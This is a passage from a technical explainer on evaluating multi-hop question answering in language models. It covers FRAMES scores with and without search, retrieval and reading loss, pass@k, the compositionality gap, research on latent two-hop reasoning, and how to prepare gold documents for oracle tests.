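Part of the rise from 52% to 66% may come from the extra articles rather than the better prompt. The 52% run used two articles per query and the 66% run used ten, so the second run could collect five times as much text. Measuring the effect of the prompt alone would require using the same number of articles in both runs.

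### What held Gemini 1.5 Pro back

The three subtractions lead to different diagnoses for the two kinds of search. The single-search columns below use the four-article scores:

| | Pro, one search | Pro, repeated search | Flash, one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search gain | 6.6 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Retrieval loss | 25.5 | 6.9 | 35.0 |
| Reading loss | 27.1 | 27.1 | 33.5 |

With one search, Pro's retrieval loss is almost as large as its reading loss, so improving the search is an obvious place to start. With repeated search, the retrieval loss falls to 6.9 points, and the reading loss is about four times as large. A developer who has already built repeated search would do better to work on how the model uses the articles. How much retrieval holds back Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore depends on the search system.

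The reading loss of 27.1 points amounts to about 223 questions that Pro got wrong with all the gold articles in the prompt. Krishna and colleagues found that about 80% of these errors were on numerical, tabular or post-processing questions. It might therefore help, for example, to give the model a calculator or convert tables into a more readable form. Some of the 223 questions may also have faulty answers or articles, although the second round of checking should have removed many of those.

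On numerical questions, repeated search scored higher than the oracle condition, which should be impossible if the oracle score is the most a model can reach with perfect retrieval. A difference in prompts may explain this. The repeated-search prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which often helps with arithmetic, while Krishna and colleagues describe the oracle prompt as just the question and the articles. The search may also have found articles that state a figure more clearly than the gold ones.

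If the instructions did help, the retrieval loss of 6.9 points is too low. For example, if the same instructions would have raised the oracle score from 72.9% to 78%, the retrieval loss would be 12 points and the reading loss 22. Giving the model the same instructions in every condition avoids this problem.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems score well above 66%, some of them above the 2024 oracle result. Many of the figures below come from websites that collect scores. Wizwand's *Multi-hop Factual Reasoning on FRAMES* lists results as of February 2026, and Wizwand's *Complex Reasoning on Frames* has a different list, as of April. LLM Stats' *FRAMES*, last updated in June 2026, has two scores that the models' developers reported and that have not been independently verified.

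| System | Score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 90.6% | Wizwand |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | LLM Stats |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | Wizwand |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.7% | Wizwand |
| LiteResearcher-4B | 83.1% | Wizwand |
| ROMA | 82.3% | Wizwand |
| Kimi-Researcher | 78.8% | Wizwand |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.3% | LLM Stats |

A model's retrieval loss is its own oracle score minus its score with search. The 2024 oracle score of 72.9% is Gemini 1.5 Pro's score when given the gold articles, and a newer model would probably score higher with the same articles. Using 72.9% as the oracle score for Tongyi DeepResearch would give a misleading retrieval loss of −17.7 points (72.9 minus 90.6), as if its search were much better than perfect retrieval.

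The systems also differ in their tools and structure, not only their models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent with live search, a web browser and a tool for running code. It takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and visits more than 200 web addresses. The code tool can do arithmetic, which was one of Gemini's main weaknesses even with the gold articles. Moonshot AI tested the agent on FRAMES on June 18, 2025, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, and warns that changes in search engines may affect the results. *ROMA* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into smaller ones, gives them to several agents and combines their results. Its score therefore measures the whole system, including how well it divides up the question.

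A FRAMES score may not involve search. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses FRAMES only in its oracle form, as a test of reading long inputs. LLM Stats does not state whether its two models had search, the gold articles or neither, so the 13.7-point difference between them could come partly from different conditions.

Grading can make an even bigger difference. *PILAR* reports a score of 11.8% on the questions it counts as multi-hop, with retrieval settings adjusted for FRAMES. It used exact match, which requires the response to have the same wording as the correct answer, apart from minor details such as punctuation, so a full sentence containing the right answer would fail. Its retrieval method and document collection were different too, so the score can't be compared with those in the table.

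#### Scores with and without search

*Open Deep Search* (Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) gives FRAMES scores for systems with and without web access. Without web access, GPT-4o scored 50.5% and Llama 3.1 70B 34.3%. With it, GPT-4o Search Preview scored 65.6%, but Perplexity's default search product scored 42.4%. GPT-4o Search Preview is a version of GPT-4o made for searching, so the 15.1-point difference between the two GPT-4o scores may partly reflect further training.

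Their own system, which combines DeepSeek-R1 with search and other tools, scored 75.3%. One of their examples shows how a search system can fail to follow a bridge. The question was how old the 1975 winner of the Lenore Marshall Poetry Prize would have been when Rupi Kaur released *Milk and Honey*. An earlier version of their system, running on Llama 3.1 70B, identified the winner as Cid Corman, found his birth year, 1924, and used a calculator to subtract it from 2014, which gave the correct answer of 90. Perplexity's system never identified the winner. It counted the 39 years from the prize to the book, guessed that the winner might have been 40 at the time of the prize, and arrived at 79.

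The paper also seems to contain a mistake that would badly distort the gain from search. It lists DeepSeek-R1 without web access at 30.1% on FRAMES and 82.4% on SimpleQA, a set of single-fact questions. The two figures are probably swapped, because the other two models without web access scored much lower on SimpleQA than on FRAMES, and 82.4% would equal the score of Perplexity's default product with web access. If the FRAMES score were 30.1%, search and the other tools would have added 45.2 points. If it is 82.4%, the system with search did worse than the model alone, though a score that high may well come from a run with the gold articles. Wizwand repeats the 30.1% figure.

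Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on FRAMES n=50 (full)* offers a cleaner comparison, with results from December 2025 on 50 of the questions. GPT-4o scored 38.2% without web search and 63.5% with it, a gain of 25.4 points, close to the 25.2 points that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from repeated search in 2024. The results include no oracle score, so the 36.5 points that GPT-4o still missed with search could be retrieval loss, reading loss or both.

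Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.3% on this test without web search. If that holds for the full set, a 2025 model could do almost as well from memory as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 2024 after five rounds of searching. The newer model may have better knowledge and reasoning, or it may have been exposed to the questions. In either case, search can add less to its score.

With only 50 questions, the choice of questions alone can easily move a score by ten points. That may be why GPT-4o scored 38.2% here without web search but 50.5% in the paper by Alzubi and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.4% here with web search but 85.0% in the April list. Chance is less likely to explain all of that 18.6-point difference, so the tools, instructions or grading probably differed as well.

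None of these lists gives scores for a 2025 or 2026 model in all three conditions. The high scores show that newer systems answer most FRAMES questions correctly, but not how much of the improvement comes from memory, searching or reading.

### The version in Inspect Evals

To fill this gap, a tester can start with existing code. Inspect Evals' *FRAMES* describes two versions of the test for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. An outside developer maintains the code, and Inspect Evals advises users to review it before running it.

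The first version, `frames_baseline`, gives the model all the gold articles at once, so it is an oracle condition. In the second, `frames_socrates`, the model has to request articles one after another. It can receive only the gold articles for that question, so it can't find a page that gives away the answers.

This makes `frames_socrates` easier than a real search in one way, because the model never receives a distractor. It still tests whether the model can identify which article it needs next. For the DiCaprio question, the model would have to request the article on the right ceremony, but it could not be misled by the article on the following year's awards. The result falls between the oracle and search conditions, and subtracting it from the oracle score does not give the retrieval loss of a search engine.

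In May 2026, two small models had these results:

| Model | All articles supplied | Articles on request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 27.5% |

Both did better when they had to request the articles. Supplying everything at once probably gave them more text than they could handle, since Wikipedia articles are long and some questions come with many of them. Llama 3.2's score of 6.0% is below the 11.5% that Krishna and colleagues got from the 3B version with no documents. For models this small, a low oracle score may reflect the length of the input more than the ability to combine facts. The samples also appear to be small, since the standard error for Llama 3.1 8B in the second version is 7 points, which suggests about 40 questions.

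The second version also has its own score, which takes points away for unnecessary requests. The page gives two different formulas for it:

$$\text{accuracy}\times\min\left(\frac{\text{optimal hops}}{\text{actual hops}},1\right)$$

$$\text{accuracy}\times\min\left(\frac{5}{\text{actual hops}},1\right)-0.2\times\text{hallucinated requests}$$

If a model correctly answers a two-hop question in four hops, without any hallucinated requests, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. The second also doesn't match the reported results. Llama 3.2 had an accuracy of 0.120 and an average of 0.58 hallucinated requests, so its mean score should be at most 0.004, but the reported mean is 0.108. The code may count negative scores as zero, which would explain the difference. Plain accuracy is better for comparing the conditions, because the closed-book and oracle conditions have no penalty for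 extra requests.

Inspect Evals has no closed-book version of FRAMES and no version with a real search engine. To add the closed-book version, the tester has to ask the same questions without articles or tools. The code downloads the articles from Wikipedia during each run, so the gold documents can change between tests. Saving the articles once and using the same copies for every model fixes this, but the tester should still check that the saved copies support the 2024 answers.

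## Testing without documents: the closed-book run and the compositionality gap

The closed-book run is the easiest of the three conditions to set up because it needs no documents or search engine, but its score is easy to misread. A few settings can change the score by tens of points, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to combine facts it knew. To find out, the tester also has to ask about each hop separately.

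### Settings for the closed-book run

Chat products may search the web without being asked, so the tester should call the model through its API with no tools attached, start a new conversation for each question, and check the logs for stray tool calls. If a tool for running code is used at all, every condition should include it. Even without an internet connection, it can subtract one year from another, so if only the search condition has it, the measured gain from search will include any gain from help with arithmetic.

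Whether a model writes out its reasoning usually affects the results more than any other setting. Many models write out intermediate steps unless the prompt forbids it. To get answers without steps, Yang, Kassner and colleagues turned each question into a fill-in-the-blank sentence and told the models not to reason. They also discarded responses that gave the bridge entity before the answer, such as "1984, United States", and responses that listed several candidates. Some newer models reason in text that the user never sees, so the tester has to switch reasoning off in the settings, which not every model allows.

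The closed-book run used for comparison with search should allow written reasoning, because a search agent reasons in writing between queries. If only the search run allows it, the measured gain from search will include any gain from written reasoning. A second closed-book run without written reasoning measures how well the model combines facts in a single step.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may decline to answer. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions without guessing and would guess right on one in ten of the rest. If it must always answer, it scores about 46%. If it may decline and does so instead of guessing, it scores 40%, or less if it also declines questions it would have answered correctly. Requiring an answer makes conditions easier to compare, because the score doesn't depend on how readily each model declines. A separate run that allows declining, with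 right, wrong and declined answers counted separately, gives a better idea of how much of the score comes from guessing.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A model's answers vary between attempts, so the tester should ask every question several times, with the same number of attempts in each condition, and average the results. Some published scores instead use pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k is usually higher than average accuracy, often by a lot.

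Suppose a model has a 14% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails four times in a row with probability $0.86^4$, or about 55%, so

$$\text{pass@4}=1-(1-0.14)^4\approx 45\%$$

The model's accuracy is still 14%. If it scores 40% with search on a single attempt, its search gain is 26 points. A tester who mistakenly used the closed-book pass@4 as the baseline would conclude that search had lowered the model's accuracy by 5 points.

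The difference between pass@k and accuracy depends on how the correct answers are spread across questions. A model that always gets the same 14 of 100 questions right and no others has both an accuracy and a pass@4 of 14%. To distinguish it from a model with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly, a tester can also report pass^k, the share of questions answered correctly on all k attempts. Pass^4 is 14% for the first model and about 0.04% for the second.

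*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, uses both pass^k and average accuracy. It also counts cases where every attempt gives the same wrong verdict. In a closed-book run, getting the same wrong answer every time suggests that the model has learned something false or keeps making the same reasoning error, while wrong answers that differ every time look more like guesses.

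A tester with more than k attempts should use all of them to estimate pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula for a question with $C$ correct answers in $N$ attempts:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 70 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 59%, and its estimates are too low on average.

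### Asking about each hop

A correct closed-book answer may be a guess or a memorized test item, and a model can answer incorrectly even when it can recall every fact the question requires. Asking about each hop separately helps with both problems.

For the DiCaprio question, the separate questions would be when the ceremony where he won best actor was held, which year was sixteen years before 2016, and who won the costume prize at the ceremony held in 2000. The last question gives the model the bridge entity that the full question leaves out. Each question needs its own conversation so that the model can't see its answers to earlier hops. MuSiQue includes its single-hop questions, but FRAMES does not label its hops, so the tester has to write the single-hop questions for it.

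The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong as a whole, among those whose hops it all answers correctly:

$$\text{compositionality gap}=\frac{\text{both hops right, whole question wrong}}{\text{both hops right}}$$

Here is an invented result for 200 two-hop questions:

| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 78 | 42 | 120 |
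| At least one hop wrong | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The model answers both hops correctly for 120 questions when asked them separately, but it answers the full question correctly for only 78 of those. It misses the other 42, so the compositionality gap is 42/120, or 35%.

The model answered 90 of the 200 questions correctly in the closed-book run (45%). For 42 of the 110 it got wrong, it answered both single-hop questions correctly, so a missing fact doesn't explain every error. Search may correct many of those 42 without supplying any new facts, just because the bridge entity now appears in the text the model is reading. The 12 questions in the second row are also worth examining, because the model answered them correctly but failed at least one of the single-hop questions. It may have guessed, memorized the combined fact, or failed a single-hop question only because of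 its wording.

Published figures do not all use the same denominator. Dividing the 42 failures by all 200 questions would give 21%. Yang and colleagues report composability, which is 100% minus the gap. It would be 65% here, although they also leave out questions that a model could have guessed.

Unstable recall can produce a gap even if the model combines facts perfectly. Suppose it recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. When asked the full question, it recalls both facts only 81% of the time ($0.9^2$), so it gets 19% wrong even among questions whose hops it answered correctly earlier. The tester can reduce this effect by asking each hop several times, in different words, and keeping only the questions whose hops the model always gets right.

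Of two models, the one that knows more facts will have more obscure questions in its denominator, and the facts in those questions may be harder to combine. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose hops every model answers correctly.

### The original finding and self-ask

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts (Khandelwal and Pavlick, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025). The gap did not shrink as the models grew. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) attributes this to accuracy improving faster on single hops than on whole questions.

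A larger model could still answer many more questions. If a small model answers both hops of 40 questions correctly and gets 24 of the full questions right, its gap is 40%. If a larger model answers both hops of 120 questions correctly and gets 72 of the full questions right, its gap is also 40%, though it has three times as many right answers.

Press and colleagues also proposed a prompt called self-ask, which makes the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and continue until it can answer the original question. For the DiCaprio question, the model would work through the three single-hop questions above in order. According to the survey, self-ask scores a few percentage points higher than ordinary written reasoning on three multi-hop test sets. Because the model writes out its follow-up questions, a program can also send them to a search engine and insert the results, though the test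 is then no longer closed-book.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks that apply one step after another, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. The prompt had ten solved examples and no instructions. For instance, a model might see ten book titles, each followed by its author's birth year, and then the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The correct answer is 1971, the year its author, John Boyne, was born. On these tasks, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters had compositionality gaps from 20% to 100%.

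For a comparison of many models, they combined 100 examples from each of four tasks:

| Models | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% falling to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% falling to 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Only two of the four tasks require factual recall. In the other two, models either translate the opposite of a word into Spanish or add 100 to a number and double the result. Some failures may also come from misunderstanding the task, since a book title followed by a year looks like a publication date. The figures are therefore better evidence of the trend than of the size of the gap on factual questions.

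*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a small test with ordinary questions. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 19 or 20 of 20 first hops and all 20 second hops, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They often stopped one hop early and gave the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Qwen3-1.7B got 12 combined questions right with one phrasing and 14 with another.

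#### ImplicitHop

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared combining facts from memory with combining facts in the prompt. They linked Wikidata facts about well-known people, places and works to build 200 questions for each length from one to six hops. One question, for example, might ask what year the director of *Jaws* was born. To prevent shortcuts, they removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities, or in which an earlier entity's name contained a later one's.

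The memory condition included only questions for which the model could state each fact separately. The prompt condition supplied the facts but replaced every entity's name with an invented one, so the model could not answer from memory. It also included 16 decoy chains with the same kinds of relation. Reasoning was turned off in both conditions.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, and 100% with the facts in the prompt. Since the models had memorized every fact, their compositionality gap is the share of questions they got wrong from memory, 36–63%. At four hops, no model got more than 12% right from memory.

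The models also had trouble combining many facts given in the prompt. Their accuracy stayed at 94% or higher up to three hops but fell to 4–29% at six hops. When the prompt used the real names, so the models could also draw on their memory, they answered 36–71% of the six-hop questions correctly.

A second test by Detkov and colleagues was harder, even though the prompt contained all the information. They listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The same models could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40%. Each fact in the Wikidata chains leads to one next entity, whereas a point in this network has about three neighbours on average, and the model must also rule out points it could reach in one step.

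Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also tested models without written reasoning. In January 2026, he reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions. Its two-hop score is within the range that Detkov and colleagues found for open models, but the questions differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

### Shortcuts from entities that appear together

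A model may answer from an association instead of combining facts, as with the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. For example, one of the 20 chains in the small test above goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and many web pages mention the tower and Paris in the same sentence.

Yang and colleagues checked how common this was in Compositional Celebrities, a question set by Press and colleagues. The celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text, for 85% of all questions and 100% of those about the capital of a person's country. A shared document doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, but if some models did, they were worse at combining facts than their scores suggested, and the true gap was larger than the measured one.

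The test set that Yang and colleagues made to avoid shortcuts, called SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. They tried 41 models on it. Without written reasoning, the two best combined the facts they knew in only about 8% of cases, but the results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
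| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall score is nearly the same as the score on year questions. If the two types had been equally common, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A single figure for a model's compositionality gap is therefore not very informative unless readers know which types of question were used to measure it. The DiCaprio question, whose bridge entity is a date, resembles the type on which models did badly.

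Yang and colleagues suspect that models combine facts about countries well because those facts often appear together in training data. To measure the effect of shortcuts, they also built a set of questions with almost the same mix of types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it.

Some successes remained after filtering, so models do seem to combine some facts. The best evidence comes from OLMo 7B. Because its training data is public, Yang and colleagues could check that the starting entity and the answer never appeared together in any text sequence the model trained on. They tested 557 versions of the model saved at different points in training. On only 12 of the 110 usable questions, the model first learned to answer the single hops and later began to answer the combined question. A shortcut from shared text could not explain these cases.

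### Teaching models invented facts

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The other 243 pairs were used for testing.

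The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they did no better than chance on the combined questions in the test groups.

The result changed when Balesni and colleagues made up only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. The languages were real, so the model already knew something about them. Over 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without written reasoning. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly 31% of the cases where it could have (20/65). It could not have used a shortcut, because no text had connected the fictional person with the answer.

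Llama 3 8B could also sometimes combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. So the same model can look incapable or fairly capable depending on how it got the facts, and a test with only invented facts would understate what it can do with real ones.

### Why the second hop fails

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, a model seems to need its lower layers to identify the bridge entity before a higher layer can look up the second fact. If the second fact is stored too low, the model will have passed that layer before it has identified the bridge entity.

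Balesni and colleagues tested this idea. If facts were stored at random depths, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and a model should get about half the questions right. The models had scored at chance, so order could not be the only problem. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not help.

Other experiments suggest that some failures occur when the model has found the bridge entity but doesn't use it correctly. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the model another chance to look up the second fact, and it corrected up to 66% of the failed answers.

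Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on symbols that stood for entities and relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in a two-hop example, even when the first had not, but it always failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

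They think this happens because the model learns to do different things in its lower and upper layers. For a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up another fact. They have not learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only in isolation. When Zhang and colleagues ran the text twice through layers with shared parameters, so that the same layers handled both hops, the model could answer these questions too.

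Shi (2026) found a related problem in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. After additional training on a new fact, such as a change in someone's citizenship, models could state it 97–100% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required using the new fact to reach another one, such as who leads that person's country. With their original knowledge, they correctly answered 51–55% of similar questions.

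Shi then replaced the model's internal state for the phrase describing the bridge entity with the state it had when reading the entity's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had been taught the fact. The model could evidently do the second lookup, but training on the new fact had not produced a representation of the bridge entity that the lookup could use.

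However, some correct answers don't go through the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of it inside Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite was clearly detectable partway through processing. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director was not detectable. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether models resolve hops in layer order, and describes cases in which a model seems to recall a later fact directly. The layer-by-layer explanation probably covers only some failures.

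#### Exposure during training

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of training data in ordinary language. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university and a friend, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. The training text contained only single facts about one group of people, but for the other group it also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

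A model trained without any two-hop statements answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The best of nine ways of adding two-hop statements to the training data raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on new questions about the first group. Accuracy on the second group stayed at 1–2% in every version.

This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' result, in which a model combined a fact about a fictional person with a fact about a programming language. But Karmim and colleagues linked people only to others in the same group, so for the second group, neither fact had appeared in a combination during training. In the programming-language test, only the first fact was new, and the model's original training data probably combines facts about real programming languages in many ways. Both results therefore fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the second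 fact is the one that must have appeared in combinations.

A model may not need two-hop examples for every fact to learn to combine them. Venuto and Venuto trained a small transformer on two-hop examples for 95% of its facts. They also showed it each individual fact in an additional format, placed where it would appear as a second hop. The model could then combine the remaining 5% too. It could not when they left out the two-hop examples or used the additional format only for the 5%.

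These experiments used small models and artificial data, so they may not explain failures in commercial systems. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) notes that controlled studies of two-hop questions often train a model only to predict the answer, whereas real language models learn to predict every piece of text. Findings from one kind of training may not apply to the other.

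### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes down the bridge entity, it can read the name back as ordinary text, and the second hop becomes a single-hop question. This reduces the gap far more than most other changes. The first and third rows below convert published accuracies into gaps:

| Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 92.4% | 7.2% |
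| Khandelwal and Pavlick, GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| Four-hop questions, average of several models | about 40% | about 18% |

The second row compares two different models, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that o4-mini's design is not public, which makes the cause hard to establish.

The third row comes from *Omanic*, for which Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions, each with at least one mathematical step. One question is which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded X years before 1968, where X is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate that X is 35, subtract it from 1968, and find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael.

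Written reasoning helps a model use the facts it knows, but does not supply missing ones. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 49.2% to 70.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 55.4% to 73.1%. When models had answered every hop correctly as a separate question, they got about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning and about 82% with it. When they had answered three hops incorrectly, written reasoning made no difference.

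The single hops were multiple-choice questions too, with a 25% chance of guessing each one correctly. Some of the hops counted as known were probably lucky guesses, so the true gaps may be smaller. Written reasoning also improved the answers to single hops, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy on the last hop from 66.1% to 79.6%. Combining the hops better therefore explains only part of its higher score on the full questions.

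When the models had to write the answer themselves, the benefit was less consistent. Exact-match accuracy rose from 17.8% to 36.0% for Qwen3-Max but only from 22.9% to 27.1% for GPT-5.4, and it fell from 20.7% to 14.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A change in how Claude phrased its answers may explain the drop.

### Which claims about model size still hold

Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger, but this does not hold for every later model family. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, the gap shrank as Llama 3 models got larger, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions than in the 70-billion-parameter model.

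Model size helps less on questions that rule out shortcuts. When models answered SOCRATES questions without written reasoning, GPT-4o combined facts only 6.7 percentage points more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 2.4 points more often than Gemini 1.5 Flash. With written reasoning, larger models had a much bigger advantage.

Karmim and colleagues left some people out of the two-hop training text. Accuracy on questions about those people stayed at 1% as the models grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would fail too, because extra parameters cannot replace missing examples, but they did not train one. They also leave open whether the long documents in real training data, which often mention related facts together, could replace explicit two-hop examples.

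## Testing with the right documents supplied

The oracle score measures how well a model reads and combines facts only if the text the model receives contains those facts. They can easily get lost while a tester prepares the documents.

### Preparing the gold documents

The tester first has to choose between whole articles, as in FRAMES, and short passages, as in HotpotQA. Passages usually make the task easier, because in a whole article the model has to find the relevant line among hundreds of others. The oracle and search conditions should use the same form. If the search tool returns whole pages but the oracle condition supplies passages, the retrieval loss will include the extra difficulty of reading long pages.

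Articles also change over time. Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) saved a copy of Wikipedia for *FanOutQA* on November 20, 2023, the day their question writers finished. One of their questions asks for the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram. The answer changes as Wikipedia is updated, but it stays fixed in the saved copy, where Cristiano Ronaldo is 38. If a question set has no saved copy, a tester can use Wikipedia's public edit history to get each article as it was on a given date.

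Converting web pages to plain text can damage tables. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed menus, headers and footers, kept the page title, and rewrote each table in Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves rows and columns. They put each table's title directly above it and, when they had to split a large table, repeated the column headings in every piece.

If the documents are in the same order as the hops, the order reveals part of the reasoning. Shuffling them avoids this, but models sometimes miss information in the middle of a long input, so the result may depend on where the key document is placed. Averaging results over several orders reduces this effect.

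The documents have to fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (short words or parts of longer ones). If the documents are too long, the software may cut off the end without warning. The tester should count the tokens for every question, leave room for the model's written reasoning, and report results separately for questions whose documents don't fit.

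Adding distractors makes the oracle condition more like a real search. They lowered the F1 score of HotpotQA's original model by 5.3 points. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models and found that replacing two of five gold passages with irrelevant ones that a search had ranked highly lowered exact-match accuracy on the questions answered from 56.9% to 54.9%. The oracle condition is worth running both with and without distractors, because the difference in scores suggests how much of the retrieval loss comes from irrelevant pages rather than missing ones.

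### How a lost table looks like a reading failure

Suppose one of the gold documents for the DiCaprio question is an encyclopedia article on the 72nd Academy Awards. Its introduction covers the main prizes, and a table lists every winner and nominee. If the conversion drops the table, the text no longer includes the costume design winner, and the model may answer "Janty Yates" from memory.

The table may also lose its formatting. If the original page showed winners in bold, the plain text lists Lindy Hemming, Jenny Beavan and the other nominees without showing who won. Nobody could identify the winner from that text, so a model that wrongly answers "Jenny Beavan" has not necessarily misread it.

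Editing can cause the same problem. The result of the 2000 awards won't change, but an editor could move the table to a separate article. A tester who then downloaded the original article would supply a page without the answer, even though the answer was there when the question's author used the page.

In each case, the model gets the question wrong in the oracle condition, which adds to its reading loss. It may still get the question right with search, if it finds another page that names the winner. To catch these faults, the tester has to read the exact text the model received, not the original web page.

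### Checking that the documents are sufficient

A quick check is to search the supplied text for the correct answer. This would reveal the missing table but not the missing bold type, because Hemming's name is still in the text. It also doesn't work for answers the model has to calculate, such as the year in Roman numerals that one FRAMES question asks for.

Checking that a document is relevant isn't enough either, as Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* points out. The page on the 73rd awards is relevant to the DiCaprio question but doesn't give the answer. Joren and colleagues instead ask whether the documents are sufficient. They call documents $C$ sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a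 place.

The documents also have to state the connections between the facts. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't show where Bob was born unless the documents also state that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, answer each one, do any arithmetic, and then give a verdict. They also included a solved example, in which the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text in the example is sufficient because it identifies the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the board's years of operation as 1963 to 2001.

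They compared several methods on 115 cases that people had labelled by hand:

| Method | Accuracy | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
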